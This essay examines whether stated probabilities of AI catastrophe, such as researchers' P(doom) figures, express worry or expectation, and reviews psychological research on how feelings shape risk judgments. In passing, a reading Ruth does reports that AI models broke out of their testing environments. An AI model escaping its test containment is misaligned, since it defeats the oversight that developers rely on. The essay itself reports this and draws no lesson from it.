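# Do stated probabilities of catastrophe measure worry or expectation?

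## What would it mean for a catastrophe probability to express worry?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, known as alignment science, replied the same night that Coxon was correct. He also estimated the chance that AI kills all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced both posts, along with one from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, who wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

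Coxon's announcement drew more than 100 million views within days, while a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, had drawn 6.1 million (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). AI researchers had traded estimates like Hubinger's for years under the informal name P(doom), meaning a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Scribner collected several in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026): 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, told CBS that the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 is zero (Dina, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, 2026). These people are not all answering the same question, because some mean literal extinction by "doom",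 others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, and the periods differ.

Several people in the September exchange expressed or described fear. Coxon claimed that executives who choose sensible phrases for the press "express fear privately". Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low but was "worried" about rapid advances and self-improvement, according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). In a post included in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" and wrote in the same sentence that he did not know his own probability of literal extinction. Hubinger's 10% might therefore reflect what he expects, how worried he is, or both. The same question applies to Huang's zero, because feelings can also lower an estimate.

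### Probability as a degree of belief

An insurer can estimate the probability of a house fire by counting houses and fires, but nobody can count extinctions caused by AI. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold therefore objects that figures like Hubinger's come from prior assumptions and judgment, with no data or model behind them, while most listeners take them as expert estimates. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) cautions more mildly that Hubinger gave a personal estimate and that such estimates "are not measurements".

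Both points are correct, but a probability can have a clear meaning without any counting. On the subjective interpretation, a probability is a person's degree of belief, which philosophers have long defined in terms of bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives the classic version, from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. If a ticket pays £100 when it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise, someone who considers £30 a fair price at which to buy or sell it believes in rain to degree 0.3. In general, if someone would swap a sum S paid only if an event happens for the certain sum pS, then p is their probability for the event.

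The definition lets us distinguish a person's *expectation*, the degree of belief that would guide their bets and plans, from their *stated probability*, the number or phrase they give when someone asks how likely an event is. The two may differ, since people can have reasons to misrepresent their opinions or to feign opinions they lack, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions. A person may also have no single expectation to report. Someone who would buy the rain ticket only below £5 and sell it only above £40 has a range, and any one figure they state is a choice from within it. This may be common with AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* says that inside a lab, a 10% figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

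People's actions are only a partial guide to how likely they think an outcome is, because actions also depend on how much they mind it. Frank Ramsey, the philosopher who helped found the subjective theory in the 1920s, compared the difficulty of measuring belief through betting to "separating two different co-operating forces". In the September posts, for example, Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn all his equity in the company for a 1% higher chance of humanity getting through. If he means it, he values that extra 1% above a great deal of money. But he could make the same offer whether he thought the chance of disaster was 5% or 50%, so a reader can infer almost nothing about his expectation from it.

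The theory itself also rules out few numbers. Orthodox subjectivists ask only that a person's probabilities obey the mathematical rules and that the person revise them in the standard way given new evidence. Someone who starts at 10% for extinction by AI and someone who starts at one in a million can both meet these requirements.

### Why nobody can score the forecast in the forecaster's favour

In most forecasting the discipline comes from keeping score. One check is calibration: of all the events to which a forecaster gave 10%, about one in ten should happen. Another is a penalty for each forecast, commonly the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Call the forecaster's expectation q and the stated probability p. The average penalty the forecaster should expect is then

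q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p equals q. Honesty pays, and shading the number costs something. A forecaster who expects an event with probability 2% and says 2% faces an average penalty of 0.0196. If the same forecaster says 10% because the event is frightening, the average penalty rises to 0.026. Over several hundred questions a habit like this becomes visible, and a forecaster who cares about the score has a reason to correct it.

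For human extinction, the first term of the formula drops out because nobody will be left to record the event. The remaining term, (1 − q)p², is smallest at p = 0 whatever the forecaster believes. A person who sincerely expects extinction with probability 10% would therefore get the best available score by saying zero.

Survival does little to support low figures either. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to two forecasters, one who puts the chance of catastrophe in the next decade at 10% and another who puts it at zero. If humanity survives the decade, the reader should favour the second forecaster by only about 53 to 47, because the first had given survival a 90% chance and the second 100%. There aren't many similar decades, each with its own newly dangerous technology, to average over.

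Betting fails for a related reason. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. He would have had no use for the winnings, so the price he paid could not have measured his degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* give a more general version of the problem, which is that a bet cannot reveal a person's probability for an event nobody can ever verify. Extinction is such an event, at least for human bettors. The usual ways of correcting a stated probability that is higher or lower than what the person expects are therefore unavailable.

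### Three paths to the same number

Psychologists distinguish several feelings that "worry" could refer to. *Affect* is a feeling that something is good or bad, often quick and automatic, such as the jolt many people get from the phrase "kill all humans". *Worry* is repeated, unpleasant concern about a possible bad event, and researchers measure it separately from how likely the person thinks the event is. *Dread*, a term from studies of risk perception, is the cluster of reactions people have to hazards they see as catastrophic, uncontrollable and fatal. Extinction by AI fits that description about as well as any hazard could. None of these feelings is an expectation, although each may influence one or result from one.

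Suppose a pollster asks Ruth, a primary school bookkeeper, how likely it is that AI will kill all humans by 2036. She says 10% and adds that she is very worried. She could have arrived at 10% in at least three ways.

On the first path, expectation causes worry. Ruth reads that models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments over the summer, which Huamani recounts in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). She goes through the arguments on both sides and puts the chance of catastrophe at about one in ten. She starts to lie awake only after that, because a one-in-ten chance of losing everyone she knows is terrible.

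On the second path, worry changes expectation. After the same reading, Ruth puts the probability at about 2%. She then has two weeks of alarming headlines and bad nights, after which she can easily imagine how a catastrophe might happen, and reassuring arguments strike her as glib. By the time the pollster rings, she really does believe 10%, and she has begun to act on that belief by cutting her pension contributions.

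On the third path, worry changes only the number Ruth reports. Her expectation stays at 2%, and she pays into her pension as before. But when the pollster asks, 2% seems much too small for something that feels so awful, so she says 10%.

| Path | Ruth's expectation | Her stated probability | If the worry went away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation causes worry | 10% | 10% | Both would stay at 10% |
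| Worry changes expectation | 10%, up from 2% | 10% | Both would fall to 2% |
| Worry changes only the reported number | 2% | 10% | She would say 2% |

On any of these paths, more worried people would tend to give the pollster higher figures, so a survey that finds this correlation is compatible with all three. The paths differ in the table's second and last columns, which a survey of worry and stated probability doesn't record. Psychologists have tried to investigate the last column by changing people's feelings experimentally and then asking for estimates. The paths can also combine in one person, for instance when an expectation causes worry and the worry then raises the expectation.

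Feelings can also lower a stated probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that part of him had resisted thinking about the subject. He asked himself whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce it. Gowers describes avoiding a question rather than lowering an estimate, but someone who avoids the arguments for that reason may keep a low expectation that the arguments would have raised. This would be a downward version of the second path. The third path could also lower the stated number, as when someone privately expects 10% but says 1% because the larger number is hard to say aloud.

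In all of these cases the speaker answers sincerely, and any influence of feeling on the answer is unintended. Someone speaking for effect, by contrast, deliberately picks a number that will move an audience, whatever they themselves expect.

It can be hard to tell whether a stated probability expresses worry or expectation. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer, repeated his estimate of 10% to 20% in an October 2026 interview with the *Guardian*. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he said he was not predicting anything and gave a number to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. That sounds like a figure chosen for effect. But according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), he had told the BBC a month earlier that 10% seemed a not unreasonable estimate, that nobody knows how to make a proper one, and that it would be silly to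 say 1%. His rejection of 1% suggests that he does have an expectation, though a loose one.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, had a similar suspicion about the September posts. She thought some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" ahead of the companies' stock market listings. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026), so a commercial motive looks weak in his case. That does not settle the matter for Hubinger, who stayed and supplied the number.

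### What each path would mean for a reader

If the first path holds, a reader can take 10% as the speaker's actual belief and dispute it by disputing the speaker's reasons. The speaker's evident fear is not further evidence, because it comes from the same belief. A reader who raised the figure because the speaker seemed frightened would be counting one judgment twice.

If worry has changed the expectation, the figure is still a sincere report and a good guide to how the speaker will behave, but it is a less direct guide to AI. The reader would want to know what the speaker believed, or would have believed, when calmer, though the calmer figure need not be better, because the worry may be a response to something real. Agreement among experts would also need closer scrutiny. Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, argues that the fear passes from person to person until "the sheer number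 of frightened experts becomes its own kind of evidence". If he is right, fifty researchers giving 10% may amount to far fewer than fifty separate judgments. This would not make them wrong. Lichtenberg makes the point using Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's work on "availability cascades", in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one.

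If worry has changed only the reported number, that number reflects how alarmed the speaker is and is a poor guide to what the speaker is planning for. The error matters most when someone uses the number in a calculation. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. In this case Ruth says 10% but expects 2%, which means 160 million, so an official who weighed the cost of a safety policy against her stated probability would be using a figure five times larger than the one she plans around.

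## How do feelings change judgments of risk?

Ruth's worry could have raised her 10% figure only if feelings can change judgments of risk. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s, when public opposition to nuclear power puzzled engineers who considered it safe.

### Dread and the meaning of "risky"

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people in Oregon, mostly members of the League of Women Voters, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Participants judged the overall risk or benefit of each item and then scored it on nine seven-point scales. These included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread.

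Answers to many of these questions were correlated. Later work by Ellen Peters and Slovic reduced the scales to two main factors, which *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) describes. One is dread, which combines a perceived lack of control, the feeling of dread and the potential for catastrophe. The other is how much a hazard seems new, unobservable, poorly understood or slow to cause harm.

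A high risk rating did not always go with a high estimate of deaths. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein reported that League members rated nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, although their typical estimate was about 20 deaths in an average year, the lowest for any item. They also thought a disastrous year would be roughly 100 times worse. Their high rating may have come from a reasonable concern about rare disasters, from dread, or from both.

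In 1993, David Holtgrave and Elke Weber tried to separate the two by modelling people's risk ratings from the probabilities and outcomes involved. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the model fitted better when it also included the dread scales, for both financial investments and health hazards. But these are correlations, and people might dread a hazard because they already judge it dangerous, which is the first of Ruth's three paths.

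### The affect heuristic

Slovic's group later proposed, in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000), that the feeling often comes before the judgment of risk. In their account, when someone thinks of nuclear power, images come to mind, perhaps a cooling tower or an evacuated town, and experience has linked each image to a good or bad feeling. These feelings combine into a quick overall impression. If a researcher then asks how risky nuclear power is, the person answers from that impression, which takes much less effort than recalling accident records and weighing the pros and cons.

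If people derive their judgments of risk and benefit from the same impression, one testable consequence is that the more they like something, the safer and more useful it should seem. People do tend to see the things they judge riskier as less beneficial. In reality, risk and benefit probably rise together, if anything, because societies tend to ban things that are risky and have no benefit.

Finucane and colleagues first tested the idea by hurrying people. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risk and benefit of 23 hazards on seven-point scales, and gave about half of them only 5.2 seconds per item. If haste makes people rely more on feeling, the hurried students should show a stronger negative correlation between risk and benefit. They did, averaging −0.45 against −0.33 for the others, after the researchers excluded two extreme items, cigarettes and solar power.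 For alcoholic drinks, the correlation across students was −0.71 in the hurried group and 0.07 in the unhurried group.

This evidence is fairly weak. The difference between −0.45 and −0.33 fell just short of significance, even on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The students with unlimited time also spent only about 5.5 seconds on each risk rating, compared with about 4.4 seconds for the hurried students.

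In a second, more direct experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. Reading that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention benefits. But the passages shifted the intended rating in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

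Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Reading that a technology had high risks lowered people's ratings of its benefits by about one point out of ten, and reading that it had low risks raised them by about 0.7. Reading that it had high benefits lowered risk ratings by about 0.6, but reading that it had few benefits did not make it seem riskier.

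The basic effect is therefore solid, but its cause is less certain. Neither the original experiment nor the replication showed that a change in feeling produced the change in the second rating. Efendic and colleagues note that people may understand "risky" to mean something like "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", in which case one rating would change with the other even if feelings played no part.

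If the affect heuristic applies to AI, it should lower people's estimates of risk as well as raise them. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot every day would tend to rate AI as safe, just as someone who detests AI would tend to rate it as dangerous.

### Moods that have nothing to do with the risk

Feelings about a hazard are hard to separate from beliefs about it. For example, a passage that makes nuclear power less frightening also gives the reader information about it. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying *incidental affect*, a mood or emotion whose source is unrelated to the risk being judged. If a sad story raises someone's estimate of an unrelated risk, the story's content can't justify the change.

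Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky tested how feelings affect risk estimates in *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983). Participants read a short newspaper-style account of a person's death, then estimated how often various causes of death and other misfortunes occur. The sad accounts raised estimates for all kinds of risks, whether or not they resembled the story, and a happy account lowered them by a comparable amount. Johnson and Tversky had expected the largest increase for risks similar to the one in the story, such as fires after a report of a fatal fire. This result is among the most relevant to catastrophe estimates because the participants gave numerical frequencies.

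In 1992, William Wright and Gordon Bower found a similar pattern for probabilities. Compared with people in a neutral mood, happy participants gave higher probabilities to good events and lower ones to bad events, while sad participants did the reverse. The usual explanation, according to *All Negative Moods are Not Equal*, is that a bad mood brings gloomy material to mind, which affects the judgment. On this account, Ruth's bad nights would make it easier for her to recall alarming news about AI than reassuring news.

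Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed a different mechanism, known as affect as information. When people judge something, they also notice how they feel, and they treat that feeling as a reaction to what they are judging. A mood with another source can therefore affect the judgment, but it should stop doing so once the person notices that source.

In a 1983 test, interviewers telephoned fewer than a hundred people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People called on sunny days gave ratings about two points higher on a ten-point scale. But the difference nearly disappeared when the interviewer pretended to be calling from another town and asked about the weather first. Presumably the question reminded people on rainy days why they felt low.

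Stevie Yap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Mood on Judgments of Subjective Well-Being*, ran nine studies of mood and life satisfaction and found much weaker effects than the original weather study. The weather study also concerned satisfaction with life, so its result may not extend to risk. Even if the mechanism is right, reminding people of the source of their mood would remove its effect only when the source is unrelated to what they are judging. If Ruth's sleepless nights come from a sick parent, reminding her of that might lower her estimate for AI. But if they come from reading about AI, she will correctly trace the feeling to AI, and the reminder will change nothing.

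### Fear and anger pull in opposite directions

Johnson and Tversky's results suggested that bad feelings in general make the world look more dangerous. Lerner and Keltner argued in 2000 that this was too simple, because unpleasant emotions can involve different views of a situation. A frightened person tends to see events as uncertain and beyond anyone's control, while an angry person tends to see them as certain and controllable. If those views carry over to new events, fear should raise estimates of risk and anger should lower them.

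The same two psychologists, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, reported four studies in *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001). In the first, participants chose between two programmes for a disease outbreak, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. More fearful people preferred the certain result, and angrier people were more willing to gamble. In the second, 601 participants compared their own chances of various life events with those of their peers, and the fearful were more pessimistic than the angry. In the third, this difference was much weaker for events whose causes and controllability were clear. The fourth induced fear or anger in participants and found the same opposing pattern, which supports the claim that the emotions cause the difference.

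In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three studies with 780 Americans. The predicted links held for optimism overall, for positive events and for ambiguous events, but not for negative events, which matter most for a question about catastrophe, or for the choice between a certain result and a gamble. They also criticised the original analysis for sometimes sorting people into "fearful" and "angry" groups instead of using their full range of scores, and for counting results as significant when they passed only a one-tailed test. They left out the fourth study, so their replication cannot establish whether the emotions cause the judgments.

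An experiment after the attacks of 11 September 2001, described in Psychiatric News' *Anger May Give Birth To Optimism*, gives better evidence on causation. Lerner and colleagues surveyed almost 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 88 nine days after the attacks. Some weeks later, they showed the participants media reports chosen to arouse either fear or anger, and asked for the probability, from 0% to 100%, of various events in the coming year. Participants made angry gave lower probabilities than those made afraid. The same pattern held for the emotions people already felt, and ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) adds that those who were mainly angry also supported tougher policies.

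The experiment mainly compares fear with anger, so it shows a gap between them but not how far either emotion moves people's judgments from where they would be when calm. The estimates were also remarkably high. On average, participants gave themselves a 20.5% chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year, and gave the average American 47.9%. Taken literally, the second figure means more than 130 million injured people. Hardly anyone in the United States was planning for a year like that, so at least some of these percentages must have expressed something other than expectation.

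The wider literature points to a modest effect of fear. In a 2020 meta-analysis, *The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking*, Shaun Wake, Jolie Wormwood and Ajay Satpute combined 136 results from 68 samples with 9,544 participants. More fear was associated with less risk-taking and higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. That average combines experiments that induced fear with studies that only measured fear or anxiety, and estimates of risk with choices. The results also varied a good deal for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

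Experiments that measure only choices do not always find that inducing a feeling changes how much risk people take. Alempaki and colleagues had more than 1,900 people think about a positive or negative experience before choosing, and found no systematic effect on their risk preferences. Participants who felt better did take more risks, but fear in particular did not explain the pattern.

### When the feeling bypasses the estimate

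In all of the work discussed so far, feelings influence a judgment, and researchers record that judgment. Loewenstein and colleagues pointed out that a person's fear may also disagree with their estimate, and that the fear may then determine what they do.

"Risk as Feelings" contrasts its hypothesis with what it calls the consequentialist view, common in economics and psychology, in which a person estimates how likely and how bad each outcome is, combines the two and acts on the result. This view allows for predicted emotions, as when someone declines a bet because they expect to regret losing, but treats fear felt at the moment of decision as a mere by-product. Under the risk-as-feelings hypothesis, that immediate fear has its own causes and its own effect on behaviour.

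People assess probabilities and outcomes, but they also react emotionally. The reaction depends partly on things that needn't alter the assessment, such as how vivid the outcome is, how soon it may happen and what mood they were already in. The assessment and the emotion influence each other, so fear can raise an estimate. Each also affects behaviour directly, and when they conflict, people often act on the emotion.

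Phobias are the clearest example of fear that exceeds a person's own estimate of the danger. Loewenstein and colleagues quote an anxiety researcher's remark that patients are typically "well aware that there is little or nothing to fear". A milder case is a nervous flyer who puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million and drives instead. Fear has not distorted this person's stated probability, so a survey that asked only for the number would not detect it. Conversely, many people give car accidents a realistic probability and feel little fear of them.

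The nervous flyer also complicates the idea of expectation as the degree of belief that guides a person's bets and plans. Someone who judged by the flyer's decision to drive would greatly overestimate how likely the flyer thinks a crash is. Similarly, if Ruth cut her pension contributions, she might really expect an AI catastrophe, or she might find it unbearable to think about retirement while her estimate stayed at 2%.

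### Probability neglect

If fear can affect behaviour directly, people might respond to a frightening possibility in much the same way whether it is remote or nearly certain. Cass Sunstein named this *probability neglect* in 2002, and the best-known evidence for it comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Some participants imagined an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. Others said how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss of $20.

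| What people would pay to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

These are median prices. If the price of avoiding the shock rose in proportion to its probability, someone who would pay $10 at 99% would pay about 10 cents at 1%. The participants offered 70 times that. They offered only five or six times the proportional price to avoid a 1% chance of losing money. The mere possibility of a shock seems to have accounted for most of the price.

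This experiment measured choices. Rottenstreich and Hsee told the participants the probability, so nobody had to estimate it, and a person who offered $7 may have understood that the chance was one in a hundred. The study therefore gives no evidence that fear distorts stated probabilities. If its result carries over to AI, Ruth might support the same safety law whether she thought the chance of catastrophe was 1% or 20%, so her support would be weak evidence of which she believed.

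It is also unclear how far the result holds up. In a companion study, 40 participants chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the prize was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when there was only a 1% chance of getting it, 70% did. That fits the idea that an emotionally rich prize stays attractive at low probabilities. But Klein and colleagues (2018) asked 7,218 people the same question in *Many Labs 2*, a project that repeated 28 psychology findings. They found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% choosing the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely.

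Klein and colleagues tried to replicate the kiss study and failed, but they did not repeat the shock study. Theirs is the only replication of the 2001 paper listed in FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a public record of replications, so the shock result has not faced a comparable test. That result may also reflect the difficulty of pricing a shock rather than the emotion it arouses. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in *Valuing Money and Things* (2010) that people become less sensitive to probability whenever they have to price something that isn't money, even if it arouses little emotion. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but a shock has no obvious price to multiply by its probability.

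### Ratings, prices and percentages

The studies differ in the kind of answer they collected, and only some of them bear directly on a number like Hubinger's 10%.

| Study | What participants gave | A numerical probability or frequency? |
|---|---|---|
| Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978 | Ratings of risk, benefit and qualities such as dread | No |
| Johnson and Tversky, 1983 | Estimates of how often misfortunes occur | Yes |
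| Schwarz and Clore, 1983 | Ratings of life satisfaction | No |
| Wright and Bower, 1992 | Probabilities of good and bad events | Yes |
| Finucane and colleagues, 2000 | Seven- and ten-point ratings of risk and benefit | No |
| Lerner and Keltner, 2001 | Choices, and comparisons with other people's chances | No |
| Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001 | Prices and choices | No, the researchers supplied it |
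| Lerner and colleagues, 2003 | Percentages for the coming year | Yes |

A risk rating is a poor substitute for a probability because someone who moves from 5 to 7 on a ten-point scale may have come to think the harm more likely, more severe, or simply more horrible. The League members, for example, gave nuclear power the highest risk rating but estimated that it causes only 20 deaths a year. So although the central experiment on the affect heuristic has replicated well, the heuristic gives only indirect support to the claim that feelings raise or lower stated probabilities.

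The direct support comes from the three studies with numerical answers, all of which found that feelings changed the numbers. In Johnson and Tversky's experiments, the feelings had nothing to do with the risks being judged. But the studies asked about events like fires, illnesses and terrorist attacks, which people have seen or read about many times. Human extinction has never happened, so people have little else to go on and may rely more on their feelings when they judge it, though none of these experiments tested that.

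It is harder still to tell whether the feelings changed what people believed or only what they reported, which is the difference between Ruth's second and third paths. The terrorism study provides the best evidence, because fear also increased people's plans to take precautions. This suggests that their expectations changed, since their plans should have stayed the same if only the reported percentages had changed. But if fear can drive precautions directly, as Loewenstein and colleagues propose, frightened people could have given higher percentages and planned more precautions without becoming more convinced that an attack was coming.

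## Are worry and judged probability two different things?

The terrorism experiment left open whether frightened people gave higher percentages without becoming more convinced. That could happen only if worry can vary separately from judged probability, so that someone can lie awake over an event they consider unlikely, or calmly expect a bad one. Psychologists have mostly tested this by asking the same people about both and calculating the correlation between their answers. The correlation measures how well a person's worry can be predicted from their judged probability, from not at all at 0 to perfectly at 1.

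### How closely the answers match

In the 1990s, some researchers measured risk perception by asking people how worried they were, and others by asking how large a risk was. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the second question calls for a more intellectual judgment. In *Worry and Risk Perception* (1998), he reported that perceived risk correlated only weakly with both people's general worry and their worry about the particular hazard they were rating. The result for particular hazards is stronger evidence that worry and perceived risk differ. If they were the same thing, a person who worries about pesticides should rate them as risky, whereas a general worrier may have no opinion about pesticides.

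Perceived risk in this tradition is usually a rating, not a probability. For *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998), Sjöberg asked 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, to rate 51 technological and environmental risks from 0, "non-existent risk", to 100, "extremely large risk". Their average rating was 41, which does not mean they thought the hazards had, on average, a 41% chance of harming them.

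Health researchers have more often asked people about likelihood itself. In 2003, McCaul and Mullens estimated that the usual correlation between worry and perceived risk was about 0.30 across many areas of health. Squaring that correlation gives about 9%, which is the share of the differences between people that the two measures have in common.

Some studies find a closer link. *Risk Perceptions and Psychological Effects During the Italian COVID-19 Emergency* reports a correlation of 0.48 between how concerned people were about their health and how likely they thought the disease was to affect it. A systematic review, *Factors Influencing Cancer Risk Perception in High Risk Populations*, found that worry and distress consistently accompanied higher perceived risk. People with a family history of cancer have probably thought about their chances more than most, which may bring their worry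 and their judged probability closer together.

Worry also depends on how bad the outcome would be, and this alone would keep the correlation well below 1. In *Risk perceptions of COVID-19 in Beijing*, the best predictor of worry was how much people thought the disease affected individuals (coefficient 0.47). After accounting for their other answers, people who judged infection more probable were, if anything, slightly less worried (coefficient −0.05).

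### Likelihood, fear and gut feeling

Many health psychologists now divide risk perception into three parts, under the TRIRISK model. The deliberative part is a reasoned judgment of probability, the affective part consists of feelings such as worry and fear, and the experiential part is a gut-level sense of being vulnerable. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* (Ferrer, Klein and colleagues, 2018) opens with the example of a brain tumour. Someone may know that the chance of getting one is tiny, yet still fear it and easily imagine being diagnosed.

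Ferrer and colleagues asked 94 people online about 32 health threats, from nosebleeds and static shocks to cocaine addiction and serious heart attacks. Participants answered one question for each part of the model on a seven-point scale. They also rated how physically serious each condition would be, and said which ones they would prioritize most if they had a limited power to guarantee never getting them.

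| Part of risk perception | What participants rated | Correlation with judged likelihood | Correlation with severity | Correlation with priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | How likely they were to get the condition | – | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Affective | How fearful they were of getting it | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Experiential | Whether they felt very vulnerable to it | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

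The correlation of 0.29 between likelihood and fear is close to the usual figure, but it partly reflects the choice of threats. People expect nosebleeds but don't fear them, and they fear heart attacks even though most don't expect one soon. For a question about AI extinction, comparing people who are judging the same threat is more useful. Ferrer and colleagues did this in a separate study of 116 people, who answered the questions about six threats twice, two weeks apart. The correlations between likelihood and fear ranged from 0.22 to 0.54 and averaged about 0.39.

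Even that average is probably too low, because people's answers are noisy. For cancer, the correlation was 0.26 in the first session and 0.54 in the second, although the people and the questions were the same. Random variation in either answer weakens the correlation between them, and a standard formula corrects for this by using each question's correlation with itself over time. Those correlations averaged 0.71 for likelihood and 0.66 for fear, which gives

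0.39 / √(0.71 × 0.66) ≈ 0.57

The correction may be too large, since it treats any real change of mind during the two weeks as noise. Still, it suggests that judged likelihood and fear are more closely related than the raw figures show, though far from interchangeable.

Among the 94 participants in the main study, the sense of vulnerability correlated more strongly with judged likelihood (0.66) than with fear (0.44). A study of flu in Hong Kong, *Comparison of Different Risk Perception Measures in Predicting Seasonal Influenza Vaccination*, found a similar correlation (0.64) between probability judgments and "feeling at risk". Whether its participants expected to get flu and whether they felt that they would correlated even more strongly (0.91). So when someone says they feel that AI will end badly, they may be giving a rough estimate rather than expressing an emotion.

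### A number that predicts little

The three-part model did not hold up well in a British test, reported in *Analysis of the components of cancer risk perception* (Riedinger, Campbell and colleagues, 2022). Two of the model's developers, William Klein and Rebecca Ferrer, helped with the test. The researchers asked 1,018 people the model's 18 questions, applied to cancer, and then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together.

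The questions fell into three groups, though not the three expected. The first contained the questions closest to a stated probability, which asked how likely the person was to get one of five common cancers in the next ten years, the probability of this from 0% to 100%, and how their chance compared with that of an average person of their age and sex. The second contained questions about whether the person's own health and habits put them at risk. The third combined all the questions about worry and fear with a few about gut feeling, such as how easily the person could imagine developing cancer.

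Riedinger and colleagues next looked at which answers predicted people's intentions to avoid cancer. More worried people had stronger intentions, and people who thought their habits put them at risk had weaker ones. The numerical answers were not reliably associated with intentions. No group of answers reliably predicted what people said they ate, drank or did for exercise three months later.

The study's separation of stated probability from worry and plans is partly a product of its method, so it doesn't show that the probability has little to do with either. The researchers chose a form of factor analysis that makes the groups uncorrelated with one another. When they instead fitted all 18 questions to a single factor, the worry questions correlated with it at about 0.9 and the percentage question at 0.35, which is another modest link between stated probability and worry.

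Riedinger and colleagues measured intentions just after showing participants a personal cancer risk that an algorithm had calculated. Some people may have repeated that figure when they gave their own percentage, and a repeated figure would not predict their intentions well. Even before anyone had seen a calculated risk, 107 people skipped the percentage question, while nobody skipped the question that asked how likely they thought cancer was on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect that those who skipped it wanted a "don't know" option.

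Other studies using different measures also found that worry predicts what people want to do better than their numerical estimates do. In the study of 32 health threats, each additional point of fear was associated with a priority rating 0.95 points higher on a ten-point scale. The difference fell to 0.51 when the analysis included severity and some personality measures, so part of fear's apparent effect came from the seriousness of the conditions people feared. Dillard, Lester and Holyfield asked 248 students and 300 other adults about COVID-19 in several ways, and found that feelings of risk were more strongly related to intentions, such as getting vaccinated, than numerical estimates were.

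*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) found that when people did not know the exact probability of a loss from a rare disaster, worry affected how much they would pay for insurance much more than subjective probability did. Making the loss a thousand times more likely had almost no effect on the amount. The electric shock experiment had a similar result, but here the probabilities were vague, as they are for AI.

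### Does the number work through the worry?

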